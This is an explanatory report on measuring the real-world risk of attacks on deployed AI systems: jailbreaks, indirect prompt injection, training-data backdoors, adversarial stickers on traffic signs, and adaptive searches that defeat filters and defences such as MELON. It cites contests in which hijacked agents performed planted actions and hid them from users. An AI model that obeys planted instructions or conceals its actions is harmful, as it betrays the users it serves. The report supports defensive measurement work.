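# Measuring the real-world risk of attacks on deployed and regularly updated AI models

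## What would have to be measured

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on examples, not from rules written by a programmer. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. Its developer then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to identify what a new picture shows. Because the behaviour isn't written out line by line, nobody can list in advance the inputs that will break a model, so people search for them.

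Adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks, consists largely of demonstrations that an input can make a model do something it should not. Measuring real-world risk also requires separate evidence of how often an attack would succeed against a product in daily use, how often anyone would try it, and how much damage would follow.

### Four kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a homework tutor never to provide a finished essay, but a pupil gets one by asking for a play in which a character reads an essay aloud. The jailbreaks that worry developers work the same way, but they get the model to help with something like fraud.

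In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. In *Can't believe this actually works*, Anna Good describes an executive who added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan. He soon received a recruiter's email containing one. Such injections work because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

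Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, continued training a half-trained language model on data to which they had added poisoned examples. Afterwards the model switched from English to German whenever a trigger phrase appeared, and otherwise wrote normally. Researchers call this kind of hidden fault a backdoor.

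Classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that the classifier gets them wrong. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and an image classifier labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a specially computed sticker on the table and took the picture again, the classifier labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence.

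### Who attacks, and with what

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists seven kinds of attacker, from a person who can only type prompts to an insider with access to logs and deployment settings.

The measured risk can depend on the choice of threat model. Earlier work on poisoning assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who can plant a fixed number of documents. In their tests, 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, whether the model had 600 million parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) or 13 billion;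 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The danger therefore shrinks as models grow under the older assumption but not under the newer one. However, the experimenters put the documents directly into the training data, so the tests do not show how many an outsider could get past a commercial developer's filtering.

Threat models also differ in whether the attack is static or adaptive. A static attack is repeated unchanged however the target responds, while an adaptive attack is revised in response to the target's behaviour or designed around its known defences. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), illustrates the difference. It describes a simulated test of an agent, a model that acts through tools such as email and file storage,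 running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing injection attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some of the simulated office tasks and testing them on the others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

An attacker who cannot practise on the target may practise on another model or system. An attack transfers when it is developed on one model or system and also works against another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US standards agency NIST, describes the typical procedure, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, refines the attack on it, and then uses the attack against the target. Transfer is often partial. When Brown and colleagues tried their toaster sticker on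 a third-party phone app, it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

CAISI and its partners did red-teaming, which means attacking a system in the interests of its developer or operator to find weaknesses. People can do this by hand, or programs can do it automatically. Red-teaming often produces a list of faults rather than a rate, and turning that list into a rate takes some care.

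### Counting successes

The flan recipe is a single successful attack. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam* describes another, in which a software developer's profile got a recruiter's bot to write in a sort of Old English and open with "My Lord". Neither story reports how many automated messages ignored the planted line, so neither can be used to calculate a success rate.

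The standard rate is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test. A good deal hangs on that "or". Imagine ten forbidden requests, each tried ten times, with a single success on each of five of them. Five attempts in a hundred succeeded, which makes an ASR of 5% per attempt. But five requests in ten gave way at some point, which makes 50%. The 50% is an ASR@10, where ASR@N is the share of attacked requests or tasks on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. In symbols, for n requests,

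$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t \le N} J(q_i, y_{it})$$

where y<sub>it</sub> is the model's response to attempt t at request q<sub>i</sub>, and J is 1 if that response counts as a success and 0 if not.

Published work uses several denominators. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen the input, divides jailbroken conversations by all conversations. CAISI counts scenarios, each pairing a legitimate task with a planted one. Souly and colleagues count the texts the model writes after seeing the trigger.

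The number of attempts behind each figure matters as much. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods, which scored 89% and 31% against the same model. The higher-scoring method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the other had only one. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%, so the comparison cannot show which method is better.

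J is the judge, the person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Some judges only check for phrases on a list of refusals, and count any answer without one as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight jailbreak methods against three small language models. One method translates the request into languages that are scarce in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% of cases (one request put to one model) when judged by the phrase list, but 2.7% when a language model scored the answers against written criteria. The team read 50 of the answers and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

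No judge in that experiment was consistently the strictest. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave zero to a method that the language model scored at 37.3%. Finding out which judge is wrong takes human labels on individual answers. For *Breaking the Assumptions*, three people checked a sample of the automated judge's labels and settled their disagreements by majority vote. Even a judge of known accuracy can mislead when it errs in different directions on different systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

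### Four questions in one demonstration

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), describes how a scammer might attack an assistant that summarises its user's email. The scammer sends a message containing hidden instructions to output a malicious link. Someone who watched this attack succeed on a researcher's laptop might draw four conclusions at once: that the attack can work, that it works on the deployed product, that somebody will use it, and that people will come to harm.

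Whether an attack can work at all is the easiest of these to establish, since one success is enough. The answer is almost certainly yes. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompts will trigger it. A developer can learn from a success where to look, but very little about how worried to be.

It is harder to find out whether the attack works on the deployed system, which is the model as users meet it, together with its instructions, tools, permissions, filters and monitoring. A mail filter might discard the scammer's message before the assistant reads it, or the assistant's interface might strip out links. The rest of the system can also increase the danger. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that text which is harmless in a sealed-off chatbot may be dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Bullwinkel and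 colleagues warn that tests of a bare model can overstate the risk, because the attacks may not work on the product, or understate it, because the tests miss weaknesses in the rest of the system.

Measuring the risk requires estimating whether attackers will use a new method. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, list what attracts them to one: lower costs, the chance to hit many targets at once, little need for skill, and better odds of evading defences. They are writing about criminals who use language models as tools, but the reasoning also applies to criminals who attack the models. Their own example shows how poorly such a list can predict what happens. Machine-written phishing emails seemed to offer all four advantages, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Writing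 the emails may never have been what limited phishing, or criminals may just have been slow to change their habits; Lukošiūtė and Swanda leave both possibilities open.

The harm from a successful attack varies enormously, but an ASR counts every success equally. CAISI reported an average ASR of 57% across five planted tasks. One was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, and another was to send the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and email the user a ransom demand. Some "successes" harm nobody. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, and a model that answers it raises the ASR.

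The expected harm from one kind of attack over a year is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed against the deployed system, times the average harm of a success. The total risk is the sum across all kinds of attack. An attack with an ASR of 81% causes no harm if nobody tries it, while one that works once in ten thousand attempts could do ruinous harm if people try it millions of times and each success empties a bank account. The factors also affect one another, because more people will try an attack that is cheap and reliable. Lukošiūtė and Swanda complain that their field measures what a model can do, which is part of one factor, and presents the result as risk.

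### A target that keeps changing

All of these answers can go out of date because AI companies practise continuous deployment, which means they frequently release changes to any part of a deployed system. The parts change on separate schedules, and different people often change different parts.

The weights change when the developer releases a new version of the model or trains the existing one further. The developer or operator can edit the system instructions, the text placed ahead of the user's words, in minutes. Somebody may connect a new tool or widen an old permission, so that an assistant that could only read mail can now send it. The filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs get new rules. The material that the model retrieves can change without any release. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and give them to the model along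 with the user's question. Vassilev and colleagues explain that one attraction of this method is that it updates what the system knows without retraining. If the documents come from the open web, anyone who edits a page, including an attacker, changes the system's input.

A test result therefore describes one configuration on one date. If each of those five parts went through two versions in a month, there would be 32 possible combinations, and a single test would cover one of them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, says that evidence on how well safeguards work in practice is scarce partly because this pace of change makes them hard to test under realistic conditions.

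Some changes make a system harder to attack. The Claude model in CAISI's experiment, for example, resisted the older attacks much better than the previous version did. A security regression is a change that makes a system easier to attack than its previous version, and it can happen without any change to the model. Once the email assistant has permission to send messages, an injected instruction that could previously only spoil a summary can forward the user's mail to a stranger, even though the model's weights haven't changed since they passed last month's test.

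## Laboratory experiments and the assumptions they make

A laboratory experiment replaces the attacker, the product and usually the victim with stand-ins. The experimenter decides what the attacker knows, whether the attacker can learn from failure, which answers count as successes, and how much of the product to build around the model. Such decisions have raised a measured success rate from 1% to above 95% with no change to the system under attack. Some decisions raise the measured rate and others lower it.

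### What the attacker can reach

Papers on attacks usually assume that the attacker has something to work with, such as a share of the training data, a copy of the model's weights or a budget of queries (inputs sent to the model to see what it returns). In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared these assumptions with practice. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry, excluding anyone who only used tools like ChatGPT. They asked respondents what an outsider could see or change in one of their projects, then compared the answers with what the six most studied attacks assume.

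| Attack | What the research typically assumed | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning that makes a model worse in general | Attacker alters 10–30% of the training data | Public sources supplied either none of the data or a large part of it |
| Backdoor | Attacker alters 10–30% of the training data | 4.7% let outsiders reach both the training data and the model's inputs |
| Evasion (adversarial examples) | Full knowledge of the model, or 100–1,000 queries | 4.1% gave outsiders the model and its inputs; 4.8% allowed 100–1,000 queries |
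| Model stealing (copying a model's behaviour from its outputs) | More than 100 queries | 35.3% let outsiders send queries and see the outputs |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | Queries and outputs | 37.3% allowed both |
| Property inference (finding out a general trait of the training data) | The model's weights | 4.8% gave outsiders the weights |

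Some 36.5% of respondents allowed outsiders no queries to their systems, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Few allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that attacks needed in eight of 11 papers on evading a model without access to its weights. An attack that needs 500 queries can do well in a paper and fail against a system that allows 50, so assumptions of this kind make attack success rates higher in the laboratory than in the real world.

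Each of the six threat models fitted some of the systems in the survey. The survey also found situations that researchers had largely overlooked, such as the roughly 10% of cases in which outsiders could see a model's outputs but not choose its inputs. Few researchers had studied whether outsiders could steal a model this way. Respondents reported only the routes they knew of, so the true exposure may be larger. Public chatbots are among the most open systems, because anyone with an account can query them.

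An attacker without access to a model's weights can sometimes develop stronger jailbreaks by first training another model to imitate it. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. This made the imitator's internal representations of text more similar to the target's. Jailbreaks that the team then developed on the imitator worked better against the target than jailbreaks developed on the same model before the training. Because the requests used to train the imitator were all harmless, a filter looking for forbidden requests would have had none to catch. The team used only models with downloadable weights, so it is less clear how well the method would work on a commercial model behind a paid interface.

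### Two hundred and fifty documents

The poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, suggests that a poisoner needs much less access to training data than most researchers had assumed. 250 documents were enough to poison both their smallest model and their largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

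That makes small amounts of public training data more important. Among the respondents in the Grosse survey who kept their training data closed, about 42% still took at least 1% of it from public sources. If a system takes 1% of its data from public sources, an attack that requires poisoning a tenth of the data cannot succeed through those sources, but one that requires a few hundred documents might. The figure of 250 documents comes from language models, though, and the number needed for the often much smaller systems in the survey is unknown.

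The experiment did not address delivery. An outsider would have to publish the documents where a developer collects text and get them past any filter. Grosse and colleagues say they do not know what quality checks companies apply to public data. Documents that teach a model to produce gibberish must contain gibberish, which a quality filter might well remove.

It is also uncertain whether a backdoor would survive later training. The team tested for the gibberish response in models that had just finished their first, broad stage of training, before the stage that teaches a commercial model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Gibberish is also fairly harmless, and it remained unclear whether so few documents could teach a model something worse, such as inserting flaws into code.

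### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

CAISI's new attacks, which raised the hijacking rate of one agent from 11% to 81%, were adaptive. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after replaying known attacks or running a generic attack program that took no account of the defence.

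The team's automated attacks all worked as a loop. A program proposed candidate attacks, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best ones to write the next batch. In one version, the program was a language model whose weights changed as it learned which attacks scored well. In another, a language model rewrote the most promising candidates over many generations. A third used the target's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would help, though the team found this kind unreliable on language models. The team also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

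Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model keeps following it. On a standard set of simulated agent tasks, the fixed attacks supplied with the set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the same tasks, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

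Filters did only slightly better. The search got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise. If the model makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from planted text. The search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% when the attacker did.

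These rates are counted per attacked task or forbidden request, and the search could make many tries at each, so they are closer to an ASR@N with a large N than to the chance that a single attempt works. When attacking the filters, the search program could also read the filter's confidence score, which few products would show to an outsider. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and they did not measure how hard it was.

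One well-known automated attack method takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to write one short string of text. About one in six of the practitioners in the Grosse survey would have let an outsider send that many. An attacker could run the same search on a private copy of a similar model, but the attack would then have to transfer to the deployed model.

Neither number is the real-world rate. The 1% applies to someone who copies an old attack from a public list and gives up when it fails, and the 95% to a patient expert with a large budget. Still, the gap undermines the 1% as a measure of a defence's strength, especially if the developer used known attacks to build the defence, because the test then partly measures how well the defence was fitted to those attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having against careless attackers.

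### Paying a crowd to attack

People are still better at these attacks than the automated search was. On a subset of tasks and defences that both attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Gray Swan AI, which runs public contests in attacking AI systems, has collected far more human attacks than any laboratory could write for itself.

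*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. The paper's main success rate, which divides successes by user sessions, averages 12.7%. Participants got every model to commit every violation at least once, so the success rate per pair of model and violation was 100%.

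The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. The attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the violations with one try at each, depending on the model, and close to 100% with ten tries for most of the models.

A later contest dealt only with indirect prompt injection, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent hid what it had done from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or 3.2% per attempt. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude, contestants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

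The way the contest collected its data also affects the success rate. Participants read the agent's response before choosing whether to submit an attempt for judging, so an attack that worked without the participant noticing counts as a failure. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and dividing by submissions instead of all attempts would raise the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger, down to the details of the tool call. A criminal would have to find these things out, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. That seems right given how much contestants knew, but it doesn't seem to hold for an attacker who has found something that works and will use it again, because the 0.5% average includes every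 failed first idea. When the team reran a selection of successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, so the relevant rate for someone who already has a working attack is nearer 50% than 0.5%.

The earlier contest shows slight signs of the same effect. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because contestants had already perfected their attacks on other models.

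### Who decides what worked

The method used to judge answers can matter as much as the attack. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 11 jailbreak methods to put 60 forbidden questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, then discarded answers containing an obvious refusal. It labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand, counting a success only if the model had understood the question and answered it completely and clearly. It then tried eight judging methods from earlier papers on the same answers.

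The accuracy of the eight judges ranged from 29% to 81%. The published figures imply that only 73 of the 330 answers were real successes, so a judge that labelled every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time, nearly as often as the best of the eight. One of the eight, which relies on a safety filter called Llama Guard, scored 78% and missed every success.

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on how many answers the judge counts as successes, so different judges would give different rates for the same model and the same 330 answers. The rate was 22% by the human labels. The most lenient judge accepted about 305 answers, or 92%, because it counted almost any cooperative reply as a success. StrongREJECT, a much stricter judge, would have given a rate of about 8%.

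Huang and colleagues' own judge, also called JailMeter, splits an answer into pieces and selects those relevant to the original question. It refines this extract repeatedly, checking each time whether it answers the question and whether it still contains padding, and then gives a verdict. The judge agreed with the human labels 97% of the time, which is impressive, but the team wrote both the labels and the definition of success. That definition also excludes partial answers, which may still help someone do harm.

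A much larger project had more trouble. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak test from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains standard tests for AI systems. The researchers put 264 forbidden requests to eight models with downloadable weights, first plainly and then rewritten using 11 jailbreak techniques. Their automated judge classified 11.08% of answers to the plain requests as unsafe, and 18.65% of answers to the rewritten ones.

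They then checked the judge against answers that people had labelled. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With error rates like these, one might hope to work backwards to the true rate. If *u* is the true share of unsafe answers, *m* the share of those that the judge misses and *f* the share of safe answers that it flags, then

$$\text{measured rate} = u(1-m) + (1-u)f$$

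Setting the measured rate to 18.65% and solving for *u* gives an impossible −42%. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would have flagged at least that share of the benchmark even if every answer had been safe. The judge's error rates on the benchmark must therefore have been different from those on the labelled answers, which came from other prompts and a different set of models. These figures are not enough to tell whether 18.65% is too high or too low.

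Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and instead grade the models relative to one another. Relative grading removes only the error that the models share. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. These three may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or replied in a form that the judge could not decode, but the data don't show which.

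The team also failed to reproduce the success rates that the inventors of some jailbreak methods had published. They put this down partly to newer models and partly to the lack of an agreed definition of success.

The definition of a successful attack matters just as much for agents. In the injection contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the planted action in about 16% of attempts. Its success rate was 8.5% because the contest also required the model's reply to the user to meet other criteria, such as hiding the action, and nearly half of those replies did not. Which rate better measures risk depends on whether the user could stop the damage in time.

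Finally, the judge may see only one of the many answers the model could have given. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. Angell and colleagues collected ten answers from each of 20 models to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts, and recorded the average and highest scores for each set of ten. Suppose one prompt gets a full answer every time and another gets one full answer and nine refusals. Both have a highest score of 1, but their averages are 1 and 0.1. An experimenter who takes a single answer from the second prompt will usually record a failure.

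*SoK*, a review of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), similarly criticizes benchmarks that reduce results to a single attack success rate (ASR), because an attack can score well and still not work consistently. In the injection contest, for example, the attacks that failed when rerun had already succeeded once on the same model and in the same scenario.

### What surrounds the model

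The MLCommons test sends one prompt at a time to a model on its own. Maple and colleagues expect complete systems with safeguards to do better, but this version of the benchmark does not test any. The Gray Swan contests added simulated inboxes, shops and code repositories, but they left out or altered other parts of a deployed system. In the injection contest, most models ran with "thinking" switched off, so they answered without first writing out their reasoning. One model, Moonshot's Kimi K2, was tested both ways on the selected attacks, and 35% of them succeeded without thinking and 30% with it.

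The more realistic scenarios may have been harder to attack. The organisers based the coding scenarios on records of real coding sessions, and attacks on coding agents succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest this is because the real records looked more like the material used in the models' safety training. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the gap is only weak evidence that realism made the attacks harder.

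Adding a filter should lower the attack success rate. Suppose one fixed attack in ten gets past a model and a filter catches nine in ten of those. If the two fail independently, one attack in a hundred gets through. An adaptive attacker, however, searches for wording that beats both at once. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the search found such wording more than 90% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by Model Armor, a commercial Google filter.

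Other parts of a product give attackers new ways to attack it. In the 2025 agent contest, attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while attacks planted in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Testing only the chat window would have missed the agents' greater vulnerability to planted attacks.

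The simulations also leave out the operator's response to repeated attempts. A company might close an attacker's account after the first dozen failures, but contest organizers have no reason to suspend someone who fails a thousand times. This omission probably makes the laboratory success rate too high, at least for attacks that take many tries against the real product.

Gray Swan has since moved closer to real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from an AI developer sponsoring one of the contests, lists six rounds of the injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a newer three-week event with large prizes, in which people attack the software that companies use to run their agents.

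### Why test the worst case

Nasr and colleagues defend testing with the strongest attacker available, despite all these ways to overstate the danger. They cite an old principle from cryptography, that the designer should assume the attacker knows how the system works and has ample computing power. A test based on that assumption measures the strength of the defence itself, regardless of what resources attackers have this year. They accept that some defences are secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. That doesn't apply to a defence that can be broken in a day on a rented cluster of processors.

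The argument is stronger because attacks are easy to copy. In the injection contest, one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes of wording. A single participant wrote all 63 attacks based on it. Finding the template took skill and many failures, but reusing it takes neither. In the earlier contest, a fill-in-the-blank attack produced 58% of the tested violations on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Later attackers can use a short program to repeat work that was slow and expensive for the first.

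A reasonable objection is that a developer who prepares only for the worst case could spend a great deal defending against attacks that never happen. Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that the attacks seen in practice have been simpler than those in academic papers.

Some unrealistic assumptions are more likely to become realistic than others. Computing gets cheaper and attack programs improve, so an experiment that gives the attacker too much time or money may describe attacks that will become practical later. But automation does not give an outsider access to a tenth of a company's training data. That depends mostly on how the operator has built the system, so an experiment that assumes such access may never apply to most products.

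Experimenters could make worst-case results more useful by reporting how much effort each success took. The injection contest comes close to this. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, at about one for every 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and one for every 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

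## Tests on commercial products

Testing an attack on a finished product involves much less guesswork than a laboratory experiment, because the product includes its own sensors, filters and other software. Such tests are slow and expensive, and researchers rarely run them. Many new cars, for example, use a camera and an image-recognition model to read road signs, and since 2017 researchers have published several ways to fool such models with printed stickers or posters. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six papers that demonstrated this with physical signs. Only two of them tested a commercial car, and each tested just one. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) presents a newer attack but reports tests only on academic models and signs printed on A4 paper.

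### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks, in which a pattern stuck to a real sign stops a car from recognising it. They chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because these had already transferred from one model to another in physical tests. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt each attack from its published description and asked the inventors for advice. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5% (RP2), 84.5% (SIB) and 98.7% (FTE) of the time, compared with the 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% the inventors had reported. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

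The attacker in this threat model knows nothing about the car's software. The team developed each attack on two publicly available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the car. They put patterns on STOP signs and 25 mph speed limit signs and set the signs up on the roof of a parking structure. They then drove towards the signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, always on sunny afternoons.

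The researchers tested four cars, labelled C1 to C4 under an agreement with the manufacturers. The four come from a list of five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. C1 reads only STOP signs, C3 and C4 read only speed limit signs, and C2 reads both. These five pairs of car and sign, with three attacks each developed on two detectors, gave 30 combinations, and the team drove each one three times.

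An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed to react to it. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations the attack failed on all three drives, and in the other two it worked on all three. Those two were RP2 developed on Faster R-CNN and SIB developed on YOLO v5, and both hid the STOP sign from C2.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
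|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The laboratory results did not even predict which attack would do best. FTE had by far the highest transfer rate and had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its inventors' tests, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate, yet one version of it worked every time on C2.

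The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% arises partly because the two figures have different denominators. The original papers mostly counted the video frames in which an academic model missed the sign, then averaged over distances. The 6.67% is a share of combinations, and also of drives, because repeated drives of the same combination always gave the same result. A car that misses a sign in half its video frames may still recognise it in the other half and display it in time.

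### Every moment or any moment

Wang and colleagues think that much of the remaining difference comes from how the cars store signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time and cleared it only when they passed its location. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

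With a memory like this, a single recognition is enough to defeat a hiding attack. Suppose a car has *k* separate chances to recognise and memorise a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each chance with probability *p*, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed at all *k* moments:

$$P(\text{hidden}) = p^k$$

An attack that makes the car see a sign where there is none has a much easier job. It fails only if it fails at every moment, which has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so

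$$P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Over an approach of 20 moments, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment keeps it hidden throughout on only about 12% of approaches, since 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.12. A fake sign that works 10% of the time at each moment appears at least once on about 88% of approaches. The fake sign is therefore about seven times as likely to succeed over a whole approach, even though its success rate at each moment is one-ninth as high.

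Treating the moments as independent is a simplification, because neighbouring moments share the same light and nearly the same viewing angle, so an attack that works at one will probably work at the next. If the moments always succeeded or failed together, both attacks would keep their per-moment rates of 90% and 10%, however many moments there were. Real approaches probably fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports that physical attacks on video systems work in some frames and fail in others, so the moments don't all succeed or fail together.

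The formula in the paper lets an attack's strength vary with distance. Let *d* be the distance over which the car can normally recognise the sign, and divide it into *n* equal stretches. In stretch *i*, the attack works in a share *f*<sub>i</sub> of the video frames. If the car travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to memorise a sign, it covers a distance *vt* in that time. The whole approach therefore contains *d*/(*vt*) moments, and each stretch contains *d*/(*nvt*) of them. The system-level success rates for a hiding attack (SysHA) and an appearing attack (SysAA) are

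$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_i\right)^{d/(nvt)}$$

If every stretch has the same rate *p*, these formulas reduce to the two simpler ones, with *k* = *d*/(*vt*). They still multiply probabilities as if the moments were independent, but they account for differences in the rate between stretches. For example, an attack that always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second has an average rate of 50%, but its chance of success is 0% as a hiding attack and 100% as a fake sign.

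The team used the new formulas to rescore the three hiding attacks on academic models. They printed the signs, tested the attacks outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times of up to a second.

| Attack | Model the attack was built for: average per frame | Same model: whole approach | Six other models: average per frame | Same six models: whole approach |
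|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Against the model it was built for, RP2 worked in every frame taken from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, and that one weak range greatly lowered its score. Across the six other models, the three attacks had an average success rate of 12.6% for the whole approach. At that rate, about four of the 30 combinations tested on the cars would have worked. Two did, a difference that could easily be chance with so few combinations.

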